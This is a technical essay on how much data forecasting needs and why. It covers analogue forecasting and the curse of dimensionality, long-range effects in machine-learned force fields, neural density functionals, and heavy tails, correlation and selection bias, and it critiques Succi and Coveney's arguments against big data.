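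Takens showed that, for a deterministic system of dimension D, m successive readings of almost any one quantity identify the state if m is greater than about 2D. Popovich applies this result to the Lorenz equations, replacing the three variables x, y and z with five readings of x spaced eight time steps apart.

The method becomes impractical when the dimension exceeds five or six. The list of readings traces out a copy of the attractor with the same dimension as the original, so a match takes just as long to appear. Hosni and Vulpiani estimate that each further dimension multiplies the necessary record by about 100. Cecconi and colleagues cite a more lenient rule of 42^D readings for dimension D, which still requires 130 million readings at dimension five and 5.5 billion at six. The forecaster also has to know beforehand that the system is deterministic. D is unknown at the outset, so the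 forecaster must lengthen the list until the results stop changing, which may never happen with a short record. Hosni and Vulpiani cite these limits as an objection to Sugihara's "equation-free" ecology, which relies on such reconstructions.

Short records can also make a system look simpler than it is. Popovich notes that a record of N readings cannot support an estimate of dimension above 2 log₁₀ N, which is 8 for 10,000 readings. A standard procedure gave a dimension of about 8 even for pure noise. The monthly sunspot series gave 2.26, which would suggest that the Sun is easy to predict, but analogue forecasts of sunspots were hardly more accurate than forecasts of scrambled copies of the series that kept only its rhythms. For a chaotic laser, by contrast, scrambling made the forecast error almost four times larger. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers published low dimensions for the Sun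 on evidence like the sunspot figure, and later had to withdraw them.

### Tides, pendulums and the role of chaos

Studies of tidal records have found effective dimensions of only three to four, even though the full dimension must be enormous, because tides are chaotic and the sea is full of small eddies. Cecconi and colleagues explain this with a simulation of five large, slow variables, each coupled to ten small, fast ones. The dimension was about ten when they required very close matches between states, but fell to about three when they allowed differences larger than the fast variables. Rough analogues are therefore good enough to forecast the slow variables, and larger errors also grow more slowly than tiny ones. Leaving out fast detail in this way is called coarse-graining, and it does not harm a forecast of the water level a few hours ahead.

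Tide tables support purely data-based prediction less than they appear to, because they combined data with theory from the start. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin and George Darwin predicted tides by adding up ten or twenty regular oscillations. They estimated the size of each oscillation from past tides at the port, but they took the frequencies from the known motions of the Moon and Sun.

The wait for an analogue depends on the number of dimensions, not on chaos. Ten pendulums swinging without friction, with periods that share no common multiple, are not chaotic. An error in the position of any of them never grows, and anyone who knows the periods can forecast for centuries. But the chance that all ten are within 5 per cent of a cycle of their present positions is 0.05 to the tenth power, so the average wait for an analogue is again about 10¹³ records. The logistic map is chaotic but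 has only one dimension, so a match within 5 per cent turns up after about twenty steps. Forecasts based on that match soon fail because errors grow.

### What the argument leaves out

The pendulum example also shows a gap in the argument. Someone who guesses that a record is a sum of regular swings can fit a period, a size and a starting position for each, thirty numbers in all. A few hundred accurate readings may be enough, and no state has to recur. Kac's lemma limits methods that wait for a close match to the present state, but a fitted function can draw on cases that are not close to it. The lemma therefore does not support Hosni and Vulpiani's broader claim, made in 2017, that a purely inductive method without theory can rest only on time series and analogues.

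Popovich tries to quantify the gain by comparing the analogue search with an "observer", a fitted model that keeps a running estimate of the state and corrects it with each new reading. For a tolerance of one in a million on the Lorenz equations, the observer settles in 107 steps, while the extrapolated wait for an analogue is about 2 × 10¹² steps. The comparison is uneven because, as Popovich admits, the tolerance is a distance between states for the analogue but an error in the size of the corrections for the observer. The 107 steps also exclude the data needed to fit the model.

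Statistics has a more careful answer. Suppose an outcome depends on d inputs through a function of smoothness s, which roughly means that it has s derivatives and none of them is very large. The examples contain some noise. Charles Stone proved in 1982 that with n examples, no method can guarantee for every such function a typical error that shrinks faster than

n^(−s/(2s+d))

Halving the error therefore takes 2^(2+d/s) times as many examples. With three inputs (d = 3) and a smoothness of s = 2, that is about 11 times as many. With a hundred inputs and the same smoothness, it is about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times as many, so the curse of dimensionality applies to fitted functions too. But the exponent depends on the ratio of d to s, so if the smoothness is also 100, the factor drops to 8. The constant in front of the formula can still be huge when there are many inputs.

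Without noise the rate becomes n^(−s/d), and setting s to 1 gives the analogue law of Platzer and colleagues, so copying one analogue is the crudest of a family of methods. Fitting a straight-line rule to a group of nearby analogues uses a smoothness of s = 2, which allows much looser matches. In ten dimensions, a 5 per cent error then requires matches within about 22 per cent. Since a linear fit in ten dimensions needs at least eleven neighbours, the record must hold some 35 million states. At one state every six hours, that would take 24,000 years, which is still impractical but far less than the seven billion years needed when copying one analogue.

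### Structure that reduces the need for data

Stone's rate is the worst-case rate for functions of a given smoothness. Real systems often have structure that makes them easier to predict, and a method that exploits this structure needs far fewer examples.

One kind is low intrinsic dimension, where the inputs visited lie on a curved surface of few dimensions within a space of many. The rate can then depend on the dimension of the surface. This helps analogues as much as fitted functions, and it is already included in Kac's argument, which uses the dimension of the attractor.

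Locality and symmetry reduce the need for past data even more. In the flame-front experiment of Pathak and colleagues, each network received data from only a short stretch of the ring, so none needed the whole ring to return to an earlier state. The same law also applies everywhere on the ring, so in principle one network could have trained on all 64 segments, with 64 times as many examples. These properties help explain how weather programs can learn from about forty years of records.

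A forecaster can also assume that the unknown equations contain only a few terms. Baldovin and colleagues describe methods that start from a library of mathematical terms, such as products of two or three variables, and search for the few that reproduce the data. Such methods have recovered equations for complicated fluid flows, but the researcher has to include the right terms in the library.

The best-known explanation of why deep networks in particular can avoid the curse of dimensionality concerns functions built up in stages. *Why and When Can Deep-but Not Shallow-Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Poggio et al., 2017) sets it out. For example, a function of eight inputs might combine them in pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, and then combine the last two, so that every step has only two inputs. To approximate a function of d inputs and smoothness s with error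 ε, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−d/s) units, as it would for an arbitrary function of d variables. A deep network whose layers follow the same tree as the function needs on the order of (d − 1)ε^(−2/s). With eight inputs, a smoothness of 1 and an error of 5 per cent, that is about 26 billion units for the shallow network and 2,800 for the deep one.

Their result is about the number of units a network needs, but a network that could represent a function may still need too many examples to learn it. Johannes Schmidt-Hieber resolved much of this problem in 2020 by proving that, for functions built in stages, the error of a suitable deep network shrinks at a rate set by the hardest single stage, not by the total number of inputs. The proof assumes that training finds the network that fits best, and ordinary training sometimes doesn't. For example, suppose a panel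 has a hundred switches, and a lamp is on when an even number of switches in a hidden set of fifty are up. This rule is a chain of two-input steps, yet gradient training, which improves a network by small adjustments, fails to learn it. A network that has found all but one of the relevant switches still predicts the lamp no better than a coin toss, so training has no gradual improvement to follow.

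### The critics' concession

Succi changed his view because he came to think that training is good at finding the small regions that matter in a large state space. Hansen and Succi write that leading language models, with nearly a trillion weights, find solutions in regions of about 40 dimensions, and call this "unquestionably a remarkable deed".

This concession is larger than they make it sound. At 5 per cent precision, an analogue search in 40 dimensions would need about 10⁵² records. Low intrinsic dimension alone cannot explain success at that level, so the networks must also exploit smoothness, stages or some other regularity. The number of possible states therefore does not determine how much data a learner needs, which greatly weakens Coveney and colleagues' point that biological datasets are tiny compared with the number of possible states of a cell.

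Neither of Succi's recent papers explains how much data a forecast would need. Hansen and Succi observe that trained weights typically look like random numbers, and argue that this is because disorderly sets of weights vastly outnumber orderly ones. Tucny and colleagues point to the exponential number of paths through a deep network. Both arguments concern how a network can come to contain a solution. Hansen and Succi also complain that machine learning lacks a systematic theory of convergence.

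The theorems on structure give the amount of data needed only if the forecaster knows what structure the system has. For an unfamiliar system, the forecaster usually has to train a program and test it on held-out cases. There is enough text and image data to do this, but genomes are much harder because each has millions of variable positions and few studies have nearly that many patients.

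## Non-locality: when distant parts of a system matter

Pathak and colleagues could divide their flame front among 64 small networks because, over a short time, each point on the ring affects only its neighbours. That division fails in a non-local system, where each part depends appreciably on distant parts. A forecaster then needs the state of the whole system as input and can no longer use locality to reduce the amount of data required. How much this hinders prediction depends on what makes the system non-local, and the literature uses "non-local" for at least four different things.

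### Four meanings of non-locality

Succi and Coveney define non-locality as "the presence of long range correlations", by which they mean interactions that weaken very slowly with distance. An interaction is a force that one body exerts on another, whereas a correlation is a statistical link between their states, which can exist even if neither exerts a force on the other.

*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard criterion for long-range forces. If the interaction energy of two bodies a distance r apart falls as r^(−α), the interaction is strongly long-range when α is smaller than the number of dimensions of space. Gravity and the electric force are strongly long-range in three dimensions because α is 1 for both. Dispersion, a weak attraction between all molecules, has an α of 6 and doesn't meet the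 criterion.

Short-range forces can also produce correlations over long distances. In a simple model of a magnet, each atom directly influences only its immediate neighbours. At most temperatures the correlation between two atoms falls as e^(−r/ξ), where r is the distance between them and ξ is the correlation length. If ξ is ten atomic spacings, the correlation drops by a factor of about 22,000 over a hundred spacings. As the magnet approaches the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, ξ grows without limit. At that temperature, the correlation in the standard two-dimensional model falls only as r^(−1/4), so atoms 10,000 times farther apart are still about a tenth as correlated. A program that learns how neighbouring atoms affect each other can still reproduce the long correlations, because a large enough simulation with that local rule will produce them, whereas a program that learned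 only the statistics of small patches would miss them.

Some authors also call a system non-local in time when its future depends on its distant past as well as its present state. Such memory often comes from a variable that nobody recorded. For example, a forecaster who counts only the prey in the Adriatic needs last year's count as well as this year's to predict future numbers, but counting the predators too makes last year's count unnecessary.

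Quantum entanglement is a different kind of non-locality, in which measurements on distant parts of a system are correlated. Suppose a source emits pairs of electrons in an entangled state called a singlet and sends one of each pair to Rome and the other to London. Physicists in both cities measure the spin of their electrons along some axis and get "up" or "down". If they use the same axis, their results are always opposite. But London gets half ups and half downs whatever Rome measures, and even if Rome measures nothing, so nobody in London can tell from the results there what Rome did. The correlation appears only when someone compares the two lists. Succi and Coveney are therefore misleading when they call entanglement "action at a distance" and write that entangled parts of a system "remain causally connected" however far apart they are.

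Entanglement is stranger than the link between two gloves packed in separate boxes. Suppose each pair of electrons left the source with its results already fixed for three axes 120 degrees apart. Each electron would carry three entries, each up or down, so at least two would be the same, and its partner would carry the opposite entries. If the electrons were measured in Rome and London along different axes chosen at random, the results would be opposite at least a third of the time. Quantum mechanics predicts a quarter, and experiments agree. In 1964 John Bell proved that no theory in which particles carry such instructions and do not influence each other can reproduce these correlations. Physicists still argue about what this implies, but they agree that entanglement cannot carry a signal.

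Entanglement also makes calculation hard because the joint state of the particles does not split into a separate state for each. A full description of fifty two-state particles needs 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, numbers. This is the problem of high dimensionality, and it would arise even if the particles were side by side.

### The cost of long-range forces

A million bodies form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, but this is a less serious problem for simulation than Succi and Coveney suggest. Since the 1980s, programs have grouped distant bodies and treated each group as one or a few bodies, which cuts the work from hundreds of billions of steps to a constant multiple of tens of millions. But these shortcuts rely on knowing the force law. Designers of programs that have to learn the law from data are tempted to save computation by ignoring everything beyond some distance.

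Whether it is safe to ignore bodies beyond a cut-off distance depends on how many there are. Suppose bodies fill space evenly, with n per unit of volume. A thin shell of radius r and thickness t around some point then contains 4πr²tn bodies. Under an inverse-square force, each pulls in proportion to 1/r², so the sum of their pulls, ignoring direction, is proportional to 4πtn. This sum doesn't depend on r, so a shell a thousand times farther away contributes as much as a near one of the same thickness.

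A cut-off is therefore safe only if the pulls cancel. In evenly filled space they do, because every body has a counterpart on the opposite side. If one side is denser, each shell leaves a net pull of the same size, and the neglected total keeps growing with distance while the imbalance continues. Electric charges cancel more readily because they come in two signs. In salt water about as concentrated as blood, ions of opposite sign gather around any charge and reduce its field by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.8 nanometres, beyond the ordinary weakening with distance. Gravity has no such screening because there are no negative masses. Cut-offs are hardly a problem for dispersion, because the energy of each shell falls as r^(−4), so doubling the cut-off cuts the neglected energy to an eighth.

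The simulations used as training data can also be too small or too brief to contain the effect. Researchers commonly train models of molecules on quantum-mechanical calculations. Sumić, Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Electrostatic Phenomenology Benchmarks for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials in Electrochemistry*, note that simulations run directly on such calculations are routinely limited to about 100 atoms and 10 to 100 trillionths of a second. A hundred atoms of water fill a cube about one nanometre wide. The layer of ions that forms beside a charged electrode takes about a billionth of a second to settle, at least ten times longer than these simulations last. More simulations of the same size and length would not help, because none would contain a settled layer.

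### A gas with all three obstacles

Tucny and colleagues chose the Boltzmann equation for a gas as their test problem for a neural network because it is nonlinear, non-local and high-dimensional at once. For motion along one direction, the equation is

∂f/∂t + v ∂f/∂x = Q(f, f)

Here f(x, v, t) is the density of molecules at position x with velocity v at time t. The left-hand side describes molecules flying freely, and Q describes their collisions. Each collision involves two molecules, so Q contains products of f with itself, which make the equation nonlinear, much like the xy terms in Volterra's equations. Q also adds up collisions with molecules of every velocity, so the change in f at one velocity depends on its values at all the others. In three dimensions, position and velocity have three components each, so a grid with 100 points along each of the six axes would need 10¹² values.

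Engineers can usually ignore non-local effects in a gas. In the air of a room, a molecule collides billions of times a second, so every small region settles almost at once into local equilibrium. Its density, temperature and average velocity then describe it well enough, and these slow variables obey the ordinary equations of fluid motion. The smaller the Knudsen number, Kn = λ/D, the better this simplification works. Here λ is the average distance a molecule travels between collisions, and D is the size of the object or channel. At sea level λ is about 70 nanometres, so Kn is about 0.000007 for a pipe one centimetre wide. At an altitude of 100 kilometres λ is roughly 14 centimetres, so Kn is about 1 for a probe of that size.

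When Kn is that large, molecules reach the probe from distances as large as its width, carrying the momentum they had there. The friction at a point then depends on more than how the flow changes at that point. Fast and slow variables no longer separate, and the short list of averages is not enough to describe the flow.

This non-locality arises only when someone replaces f with a few averages at each point, just as the past starts to matter when someone leaves out the predators. The molecules affect each other only when they collide, and the full equation for f is local in space. A forecaster can therefore sometimes avoid non-locality by tracking more variables, but this requires more data.

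### Force fields with a cut-off

Machine-learned force fields are the best-documented case of learned models failing because they ignore distant parts of a system. A force field is a rule that gives the energy of a set of atoms, and the force on each, from their positions. Chemists fit the rule to quantum-mechanical calculations, then use it to simulate many more atoms for much longer than those calculations can. Sumić and colleagues estimate that a simulation step takes ten thousand to a million times less computation than the quantum calculation.

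Most designs follow one that Jörg Behler and Michele Parrinello published in 2007. The total energy is a sum of atomic energies, each depending only on the atom's neighbours within a cut-off distance, typically 5 to 8 ångströms (0.5 to 0.8 nanometres). Newer versions extend this range by message passing, which repeatedly updates each atom's numerical description using those of its neighbours. Two rounds with a 5-ångström cut-off can reach 10 ångströms, but only if there are atoms in between to relay the information.

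Wong, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Range Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Defect Energetics in SrTiO3*, compared MACE, a local force field of this kind, with three designs that add long-range effects. MACE-LES assigns each atom a hidden charge and adds the electric energy of all the charges. MACE-POLAR also adjusts its charges to the electric field and makes them add up to the correct total. LOREM uses a long-range electric sum to pass messages between distant atoms, but its energy has no separate electric term.

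The first test system was two opposite charges in an otherwise empty box 80 ångströms wide, for which the exact energy is easy to calculate. The models were trained on separations below 30 ångströms. The four tests used separations of 30 to 40 ångströms, a larger box, a chain of displaced charges, and a long, narrow box. MACE failed all four because its predicted energy stops changing beyond its cut-off distance. MACE-LES passed all four. MACE-POLAR and LOREM passed some but failed in the narrow box.

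Wong and colleagues then removed one strontium and one oxygen atom from a crystal of strontium titanate, leaving two oppositely charged gaps. When they trained the models on quantum-mechanical data for the real crystal, MACE did much better than it had in the empty box and reproduced the general trend in energy as the gaps moved apart. Atoms between the gaps relay information, and the crystal screens charges strongly. MACE's predictions were still inaccurate, though. The table gives each model's error, in thousandths of an electronvolt, for the energy barrier that an oxygen atom must cross to hop into the empty site. The true barriers are about 550 to 750 in the same units.

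| Model | Gaps 2.75 Å apart | 12.6 Å apart | 22.5 Å apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE (local) | +184 | +138 | +122 |
| MACE-LES | +6 | +31 | −35 |
| MACE-POLAR | +33 | +53 | +10 |
| LOREM | +53 | +59 | +40 |

The hopping rate depends exponentially on the barrier, so overestimating the barrier by 184 meV makes hopping about a thousand times too slow at room temperature, but only about four times too slow at 1,600 kelvin. This may be why the four models gave much the same activation energy, within their uncertainties, when Wong and colleagues simulated oxygen movement at 1,600 to 1,900 kelvin.

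They attribute the local model's errors to the missing long-range electric force. That cannot fully explain the errors in any simple way, because the largest one occurs when the gaps are 2.75 ångströms apart, well inside the cut-off. A likely explanation is that MACE has to fit the electric energy of the whole crystal with a formula that has no term for it, which also distorts its short-range part. MACE-LES, which adds the electric term to the same local model, is more accurate than MACE at every separation.

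### Repairs, and what they leave out

The hidden charges in MACE-LES come from latent Ewald summation, named after a standard way of adding up electric forces in a repeating crystal. *A universal augmentation framework for long-range electrostatics in machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) explains that the method infers the charges from energies and forces alone and can be added to existing local models. The energy can be right even if the hidden charges are not physically correct. *Long-range electrostatics in atomistic machine learning* (2026) reports that a related approach, which describes each atom partly by the electric potential of all the others, recovers exactly how the binding between charged and polar molecules weakens with distance. Both methods work at distances absent from the training data because their designers built in the 1/r law.

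In *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, modeled molecules without building in a physical law for how distant atoms interact. Their model, AllScAIP, applies attention, the operation in language models that lets every word influence every other, to all pairs of atoms. They trained it on about 100 million quantum-mechanical calculations. In a test that compresses and stretches groups of molecules, the best version had an error of 10 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV). The versions whose forces conserve energy, which matters for long simulations, had errors of 15 to 36 meV, and other models had errors of 32 to 245 meV. Removing the all-pairs attention from a version trained on the same data raised its error on biological molecules from 0.15 to 0.40 meV per atom. Built-in information about angles and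 distances mattered less as the data and the model grew.

This is good evidence that a program can learn long-range effects from data if its design lets distant atoms affect each other and the data contain those effects. In simulations of 39 liquids, AllScAIP also predicted densities and heats of vaporization better than a model with hidden charges. However, its computation grows as the square of the number of atoms. Qu and colleagues aim at systems of 1,000 to 100,000 atoms, and with a million atoms the model would again have to handle 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. Sumić and colleagues also point out that such a design does not make the learned interaction energy fall off as 1/r beyond the distances in its data.

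Local models do not always need long-range corrections. Creed and colleagues report that local models accurately predict the properties of a uniform liquid but fail for its vapour and for small clusters, and that short-range models can get the orientation of molecules wrong. They find that interfaces and other uneven systems are the most sensitive to long-range forces, as the shell argument would suggest, because the pulls do not cancel there. They also describe tests, such as small clusters of salt, that researchers once thought a model could pass only by letting charge move between distant atoms. Local models with a long enough effective cut-off have since passed them.

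Adding the electric force to a model is not enough when the charges depend on distant atoms. Sumić and colleagues distinguish this case from long-range forces between fixed charges, which attract each other through a 1/r law although each charge may depend only on its surroundings. In a metal electrode, charge flows across the whole surface when an ion approaches, so the charge on one atom depends on atoms far away. They have published tests for this and three other electrical effects, with quantum-mechanical reference values, but have not yet scored existing models on them. Some long-range effects are not electrical in this sense. In a cumulene, a straight chain of carbon atoms joined by double bonds, twisting one end changes the energy by an amount that depends on the angle of the other end, because the electrons spread along the chain.

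### The forecast about electronic structure

The energies used to train force fields come from calculating a molecule's electronic structure, the arrangement of its electrons. Succi and Coveney argued that machine learning had no chance here because each molecule is a problem in a class of its own and solved examples are scarce. The obstacle they had in mind was real. In *From digital hype to analogue reality* (2020), Coveney and Highfield explain that the computation needed for the most accurate calculations grows factorially with the number of orbitals, the functions that describe the electrons. At that rate, going from 10 orbitals to 20 multiplies the work by about 670 billion.

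Chemists mostly use density functional theory, an approach that takes less computation and that Walter Kohn and others developed in the 1960s. It replaces the joint state of all the electrons with their density, a function of only three variables. In principle this loses no information, but the formula for one part of the energy, the exchange–correlation functional, is unknown, and chemists have written hundreds of approximations to it. The exact functional is non-local, because the energy depends on how the densities at different points combine.

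The exact functional is also the same for every molecule and material, so an example from one molecule carries information about all the others. This undermines the argument that each molecule is in a class of its own.

Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, used this to train a neural functional called Skala at Microsoft. Because solved examples were scarce, they calculated more. The current version was trained on about 400,000 energy differences, most of them for small molecules and computed with methods accurate to about one kilocalorie per mole, which chemists call chemical accuracy. An error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole in an energy barrier changes the predicted speed of a reaction at room temperature tenfold.

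On GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical problems, Skala had a weighted average error of 2.80 kilocalories per mole, against 3.23 for the best conventional functional in the comparison. It was the most accurate on 32 of the 55 sets, and conventional functionals of similar accuracy take three to six times as long to evaluate. Luise and colleagues removed from the training data every molecule of more than two atoms that also appears in the test. Another functional that is partly a neural network had an error of 2.47, but its training data included part of the test. Skala's error roughly doubled when Luise and colleagues trained it without the part that combines information from different points in space.

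Skala's error on the relative energies of different forms of C₆₀, a cage of sixty carbon atoms, was 8.2 kilocalories per mole, compared with 2.4 for a widely used older functional. Skala takes dispersion, the weak long-range attraction between molecules, from a fixed formula instead of learning it. It has had little training on transition metals, and almost none on molecules whose electrons are strongly correlated, because accurate examples take a great deal of computation. Its training data also contained no solids. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to solids unchanged, and it predicted the binding energies of thirteen forms of ice to within 0.28 kilocalories per mole on average. Its band gaps, which determine whether a material conducts electricity, were off by 0.43 electronvolts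 on average, about as accurate as those from conventional functionals that need more computation. But it consistently underestimated the spacing between atoms in crystals.

Succi and Coveney's forecast was therefore wrong, but Skala does not show that data can replace theory. Most of the energy comes from known physics, and the network supplies only a correction. The network's training examples were also produced using theory.

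Neural wavefunctions need no solved examples. The network represents the joint state of all the electrons, and a program adjusts its weights to make the energy as low as possible. Quantum mechanics guarantees that no trial state can have an energy below the true lowest one, so a lower energy is always a better answer. Groups at DeepMind and in Berlin published successful networks in 2020. DeepMind's FermiNet recovered 99.8 per cent of the correlation energy, the part that simple approximations miss, in the smallest molecules it treated, and about 97 per cent in bicyclobutane, which has 30 electrons. The missing 3 per cent is still more than ten kilocalories per mole, though part of it cancels when chemists compare similar molecules. By 2023 such networks had treated pairs of benzene molecules, with 84 electrons. Each new molecule originally needed its own long optimization, and the computation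 per step grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of electrons, so these methods are still far from being able to treat proteins. However, they do well on some of the strongly correlated cases where Skala lacks training data, such as a nitrogen molecule as its two atoms are pulled apart.

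## When more data do not reduce the error

Succi and Coveney's three barriers are properties of the system being forecast. They also make a statistical argument about the data, claiming that in complex systems the error of an estimate falls so slowly as records accumulate that even petabytes may not help, and that beyond some point more records do harm.

### The square-root rule and heavy tails

By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent measurements approaches the true mean. If single measurements have a standard deviation of σ, the average of N of them has a typical error of σ/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many measurements. For example, if adult heights have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the average height of 100 people chosen at random is typically off by about 1 centimetre, and that of 10,000 people by about 1 millimetre. Succi and Coveney attribute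 much of the faith in big data to this rule, and point out that it assumes a finite variance σ² and independent measurements.

To show what happens without a finite variance, they imagine heights that follow the Lorentz distribution. Its curve resembles the Gaussian bell curve near the centre but has heavy tails, so extreme values are far more common. The chance of exceeding a height x is 1/2 − (1/π) arctan((x − m)/a), where m is the centre and a the width. With m = 1.75 metres and a = 10 centimetres, about 3.2 per cent of people would be taller than 2.75 metres and 1.6 per cent taller than 3.75 metres. Under a Gaussian with the same centre and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, fewer than one person in 10²³ would be taller than 2.75 metres.

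The average of a million Lorentz-distributed heights is as scattered as a single height, because occasionally one extreme height dominates the sum. The median, the height of the middle person, is still reliable, with a typical error of πa/(2√N), or 1.6 millimetres for 10,000 people. The error in the proportion of people above 2.75 metres also follows the square-root rule, since each person counts as 0 or 1 and the variance of such a variable is finite whatever the tails look like. Heavy tails therefore make some quantities very hard to estimate from data, but not all. Succi and Coveney call infinite variance "a bit far-fetched", because real measurements are finite.

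Many real datasets lie between the two distributions. In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Taleb (2018) proposed κ, a measure of how slowly averages settle, which is 0 for the Gaussian and 1 in the worst case. By the formula in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), the error of an average falls as N^(−1/3) when κ is 0.5, so halving the error takes eight times the data.

### High moments

Succi and Coveney argue that the mean and variance don't describe heavy-tailed data well enough, so one must estimate higher moments too. The moment of order q is the average of x^q, and it depends more on rare extremes as q grows. They say the error in estimating it probably falls only as N^(−1/q), where N is the number of samples. Halving the error in an eighth moment would then take 2⁸, or 256, times the data.

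The N^(−1/8) rate for the error in an eighth moment is stated without a derivation, and it is wrong for most data. An eighth moment is an average of the numbers x⁸, so the square-root rule applies to it whenever those numbers have a finite variance. Halving the error then takes four times the data. Researchers who measure turbulence rely on this rule. According to *Controlling the dimensionality of low-Rm MHD turbulence experimentally* (2017), a tenfold smaller relative error in a moment requires a hundred times as many independent samples. The N^(−1/8) rate does occur if the chance that x⁸ exceeds some large value t falls as t^(−8/7), but then the tail is so heavy that the moment is barely finite.

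The amount of data needed to estimate a moment rises steeply with its order. For a Gaussian centred on zero, about 200 independent readings give the second moment to within 10 per cent, but the eighth moment takes about 18,000. If the tails fall exponentially on both sides, which is slower than a Gaussian's, the eighth moment takes about 1.3 million. *Multifractality of Inverse Statistics of Exit Distances in 3D Fully Developed Turbulence* puts the limit for its own 17 million data points at the eighth order. Measuring a twelfth-order moment precisely with a laser technique could take "many generations of graduate students", according to *Explorations into the inertial and integral scales of homogeneous axisymmetric turbulence* (2012). Physicists need such moments to test theories of turbulence, but forecasting next week's wind speed doesn't require them.

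### What correlation does to a sample

Succi and Coveney expect heavy tails in complex systems because events there influence later events, as when a whiff of turbulent air leaving a car's windscreen changes the air that the next whiff meets. They conclude that correlated data are not Gaussian, but correlated data can be Gaussian. If each day's departure from the normal temperature is 0.9 times the previous day's departure plus a random Gaussian push, successive days are strongly correlated, yet the departures follow a bell curve exactly. Heavy tails can also occur without correlation, as in independent draws from a Lorentz distribution. Feedback is a better reason to expect heavy tails. If a large value makes a still larger one more likely, as when rising prices attract buyers, extremes tend to become common. Succi and Coveney offer this as a heuristic and say they know of no rigorous proof.

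Correlation does reduce how much each reading is worth. If ρ_k is the correlation between readings k steps apart, the effective sample size, the number of independent readings that would give an equally accurate average, is about

N_eff = N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

In the temperature example ρ_k is 0.9^k, so the sum is 9 and the divisor is 19. Ten years of daily readings (3,650) are equivalent to about 190 independent ones. The error of the ten-year average is about 4.4 times what it would be if the readings were independent, but it still falls as 1/√N. The central limit theorem, by which averages of many readings follow a bell curve, also holds when the variance is finite and the dependence between readings fades fast enough.

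The square-root rule breaks down when the sum in the formula grows without limit. If ρ_k falls as k^(−0.6), the error of the average falls only as N^(−0.3), and halving it takes ten times the data. In 1951 the hydrologist Harold Hurst reported behaviour of roughly this kind in centuries of records of the Nile. Correlations that never fade are worse. If every pair of readings has a correlation of 0.01, perhaps because the same slightly miscalibrated instrument took them all, the average of a billion readings is no more accurate than the average of 100 independent ones. Succi and Coveney are right that complex systems can break the square-root rule, but only when the tails are very heavy or the correlations very persistent, and a forecaster has to check for these in each case.

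### Patterns that appear by chance

They also asserted that the link between correlation and causation grows exponentially weaker as data grow. Their evidence is a proof in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016), which uses theorems about patterns that every large enough collection must contain. For example, the string 01100110 contains no three equal digits at equal spacing, but adding a ninth digit always creates some: 011001100 has zeros in positions 1, 5 and 9, and 011001101 has ones in positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 strings of nine binary digits contain such an equally spaced triple. Van der Waerden's theorem extends this to equally spaced sequences of any length and to any number of different digits, provided the string is long enough. Ramsey's theorem is a similar result about relations, which implies that any group of six people includes three who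 all know one another or three who are all strangers.

A large database must contain regularities merely because it is large. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They show that almost all long strings are random, in the sense that no program can compress them much, and conclude that most correlations in big data are spurious.

The theorems are correct, but they show less than this. The regularities they guarantee are small. A lower bound that Elwyn Berlekamp proved in 1968 implies that a string of a trillion binary digits need not contain even 38 equal digits at equal spacing. The statement that almost all strings are random also counts every possible string equally, whereas actual databases record something. Calude and Longo calculate that a random string of 2,048 digits has a chance of less than 10⁻⁸² of shrinking by 13.6 per cent,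 the average reduction that the best compression programs achieve. Real files are evidently very unlike random strings. The proof therefore does not bear on the ratio of true to false correlations in a real database, although Succi and Coveney take it to show that this ratio falls steeply with size.

The proof also does not cover patterns that someone has checked on fresh data. Zeros in positions 1, 5 and 9 give no reason to expect another in position 13, and a forecaster who relies on such patterns will soon notice that only about half the predictions are right. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 unrelated variables, which form 499,500 pairs, and accepts any correlation that chance would produce only once in a thousand tries. About 500 pairs will pass. If the researcher tests those 500 on new records by the same standard, an average of only 0.5 pairs will pass again.

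Adding variables to a database creates more pairs and so more coincidental correlations, but adding records also makes those correlations weaker. Among half a million pairs of unrelated variables, the strongest correlation is typically about 0.45 with 100 records of each variable and about 0.05 with 10,000. Coveney accepts something similar in *When we can trust computers (and when we can't)*, where he and Highfield repeat the claim that false correlations multiply with data but add that bigger and better-designed studies usually remove them.

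A correlation that survives such checks still need not be causal. This matters a great deal for intervention but less for forecasting, as long as conditions stay the same. Calude and Longo mention that by about 1200, centuries before Newton, some astronomers could reliably predict solar eclipses from regularities in past observations. But conditions do change, as Google found when its estimates of flu from web searches became inaccurate.

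### Large samples that are biased

Fresh data of the same kind will not reveal a bias in how the data came to be collected. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for this case. Suppose a dataset contains n of the N members of a population, and someone uses its average to estimate the average of the whole population. However those n members got into the dataset,

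error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f = n/N is the fraction of the population recorded, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population. The third factor, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between the quantity and being in the dataset (1 for members who are, 0 for those who are not). In a simple random sample, ρ is typically about 1/√N, which is tiny for a large population. When people select themselves, nothing makes ρ shrink as the population grows. Comparing the two cases gives the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate:

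n_eff ≈ f / ((1 − f)ρ²)

Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed roughly that the late polls together had reached 1 per cent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. From a large survey and the actual result, he estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump. The formula then gives an effective sample size of 0.01/(0.99 × 0.000025), or about 400. In a tied race, a correlation this small arises if 0.95 per cent of Trump's supporters and 1.05 per cent of everyone else answer the pollsters. A pollster who treated the 2.3 million as a random sample would report a margin of error below 0.1 percentage points, when the true margin was about 5.

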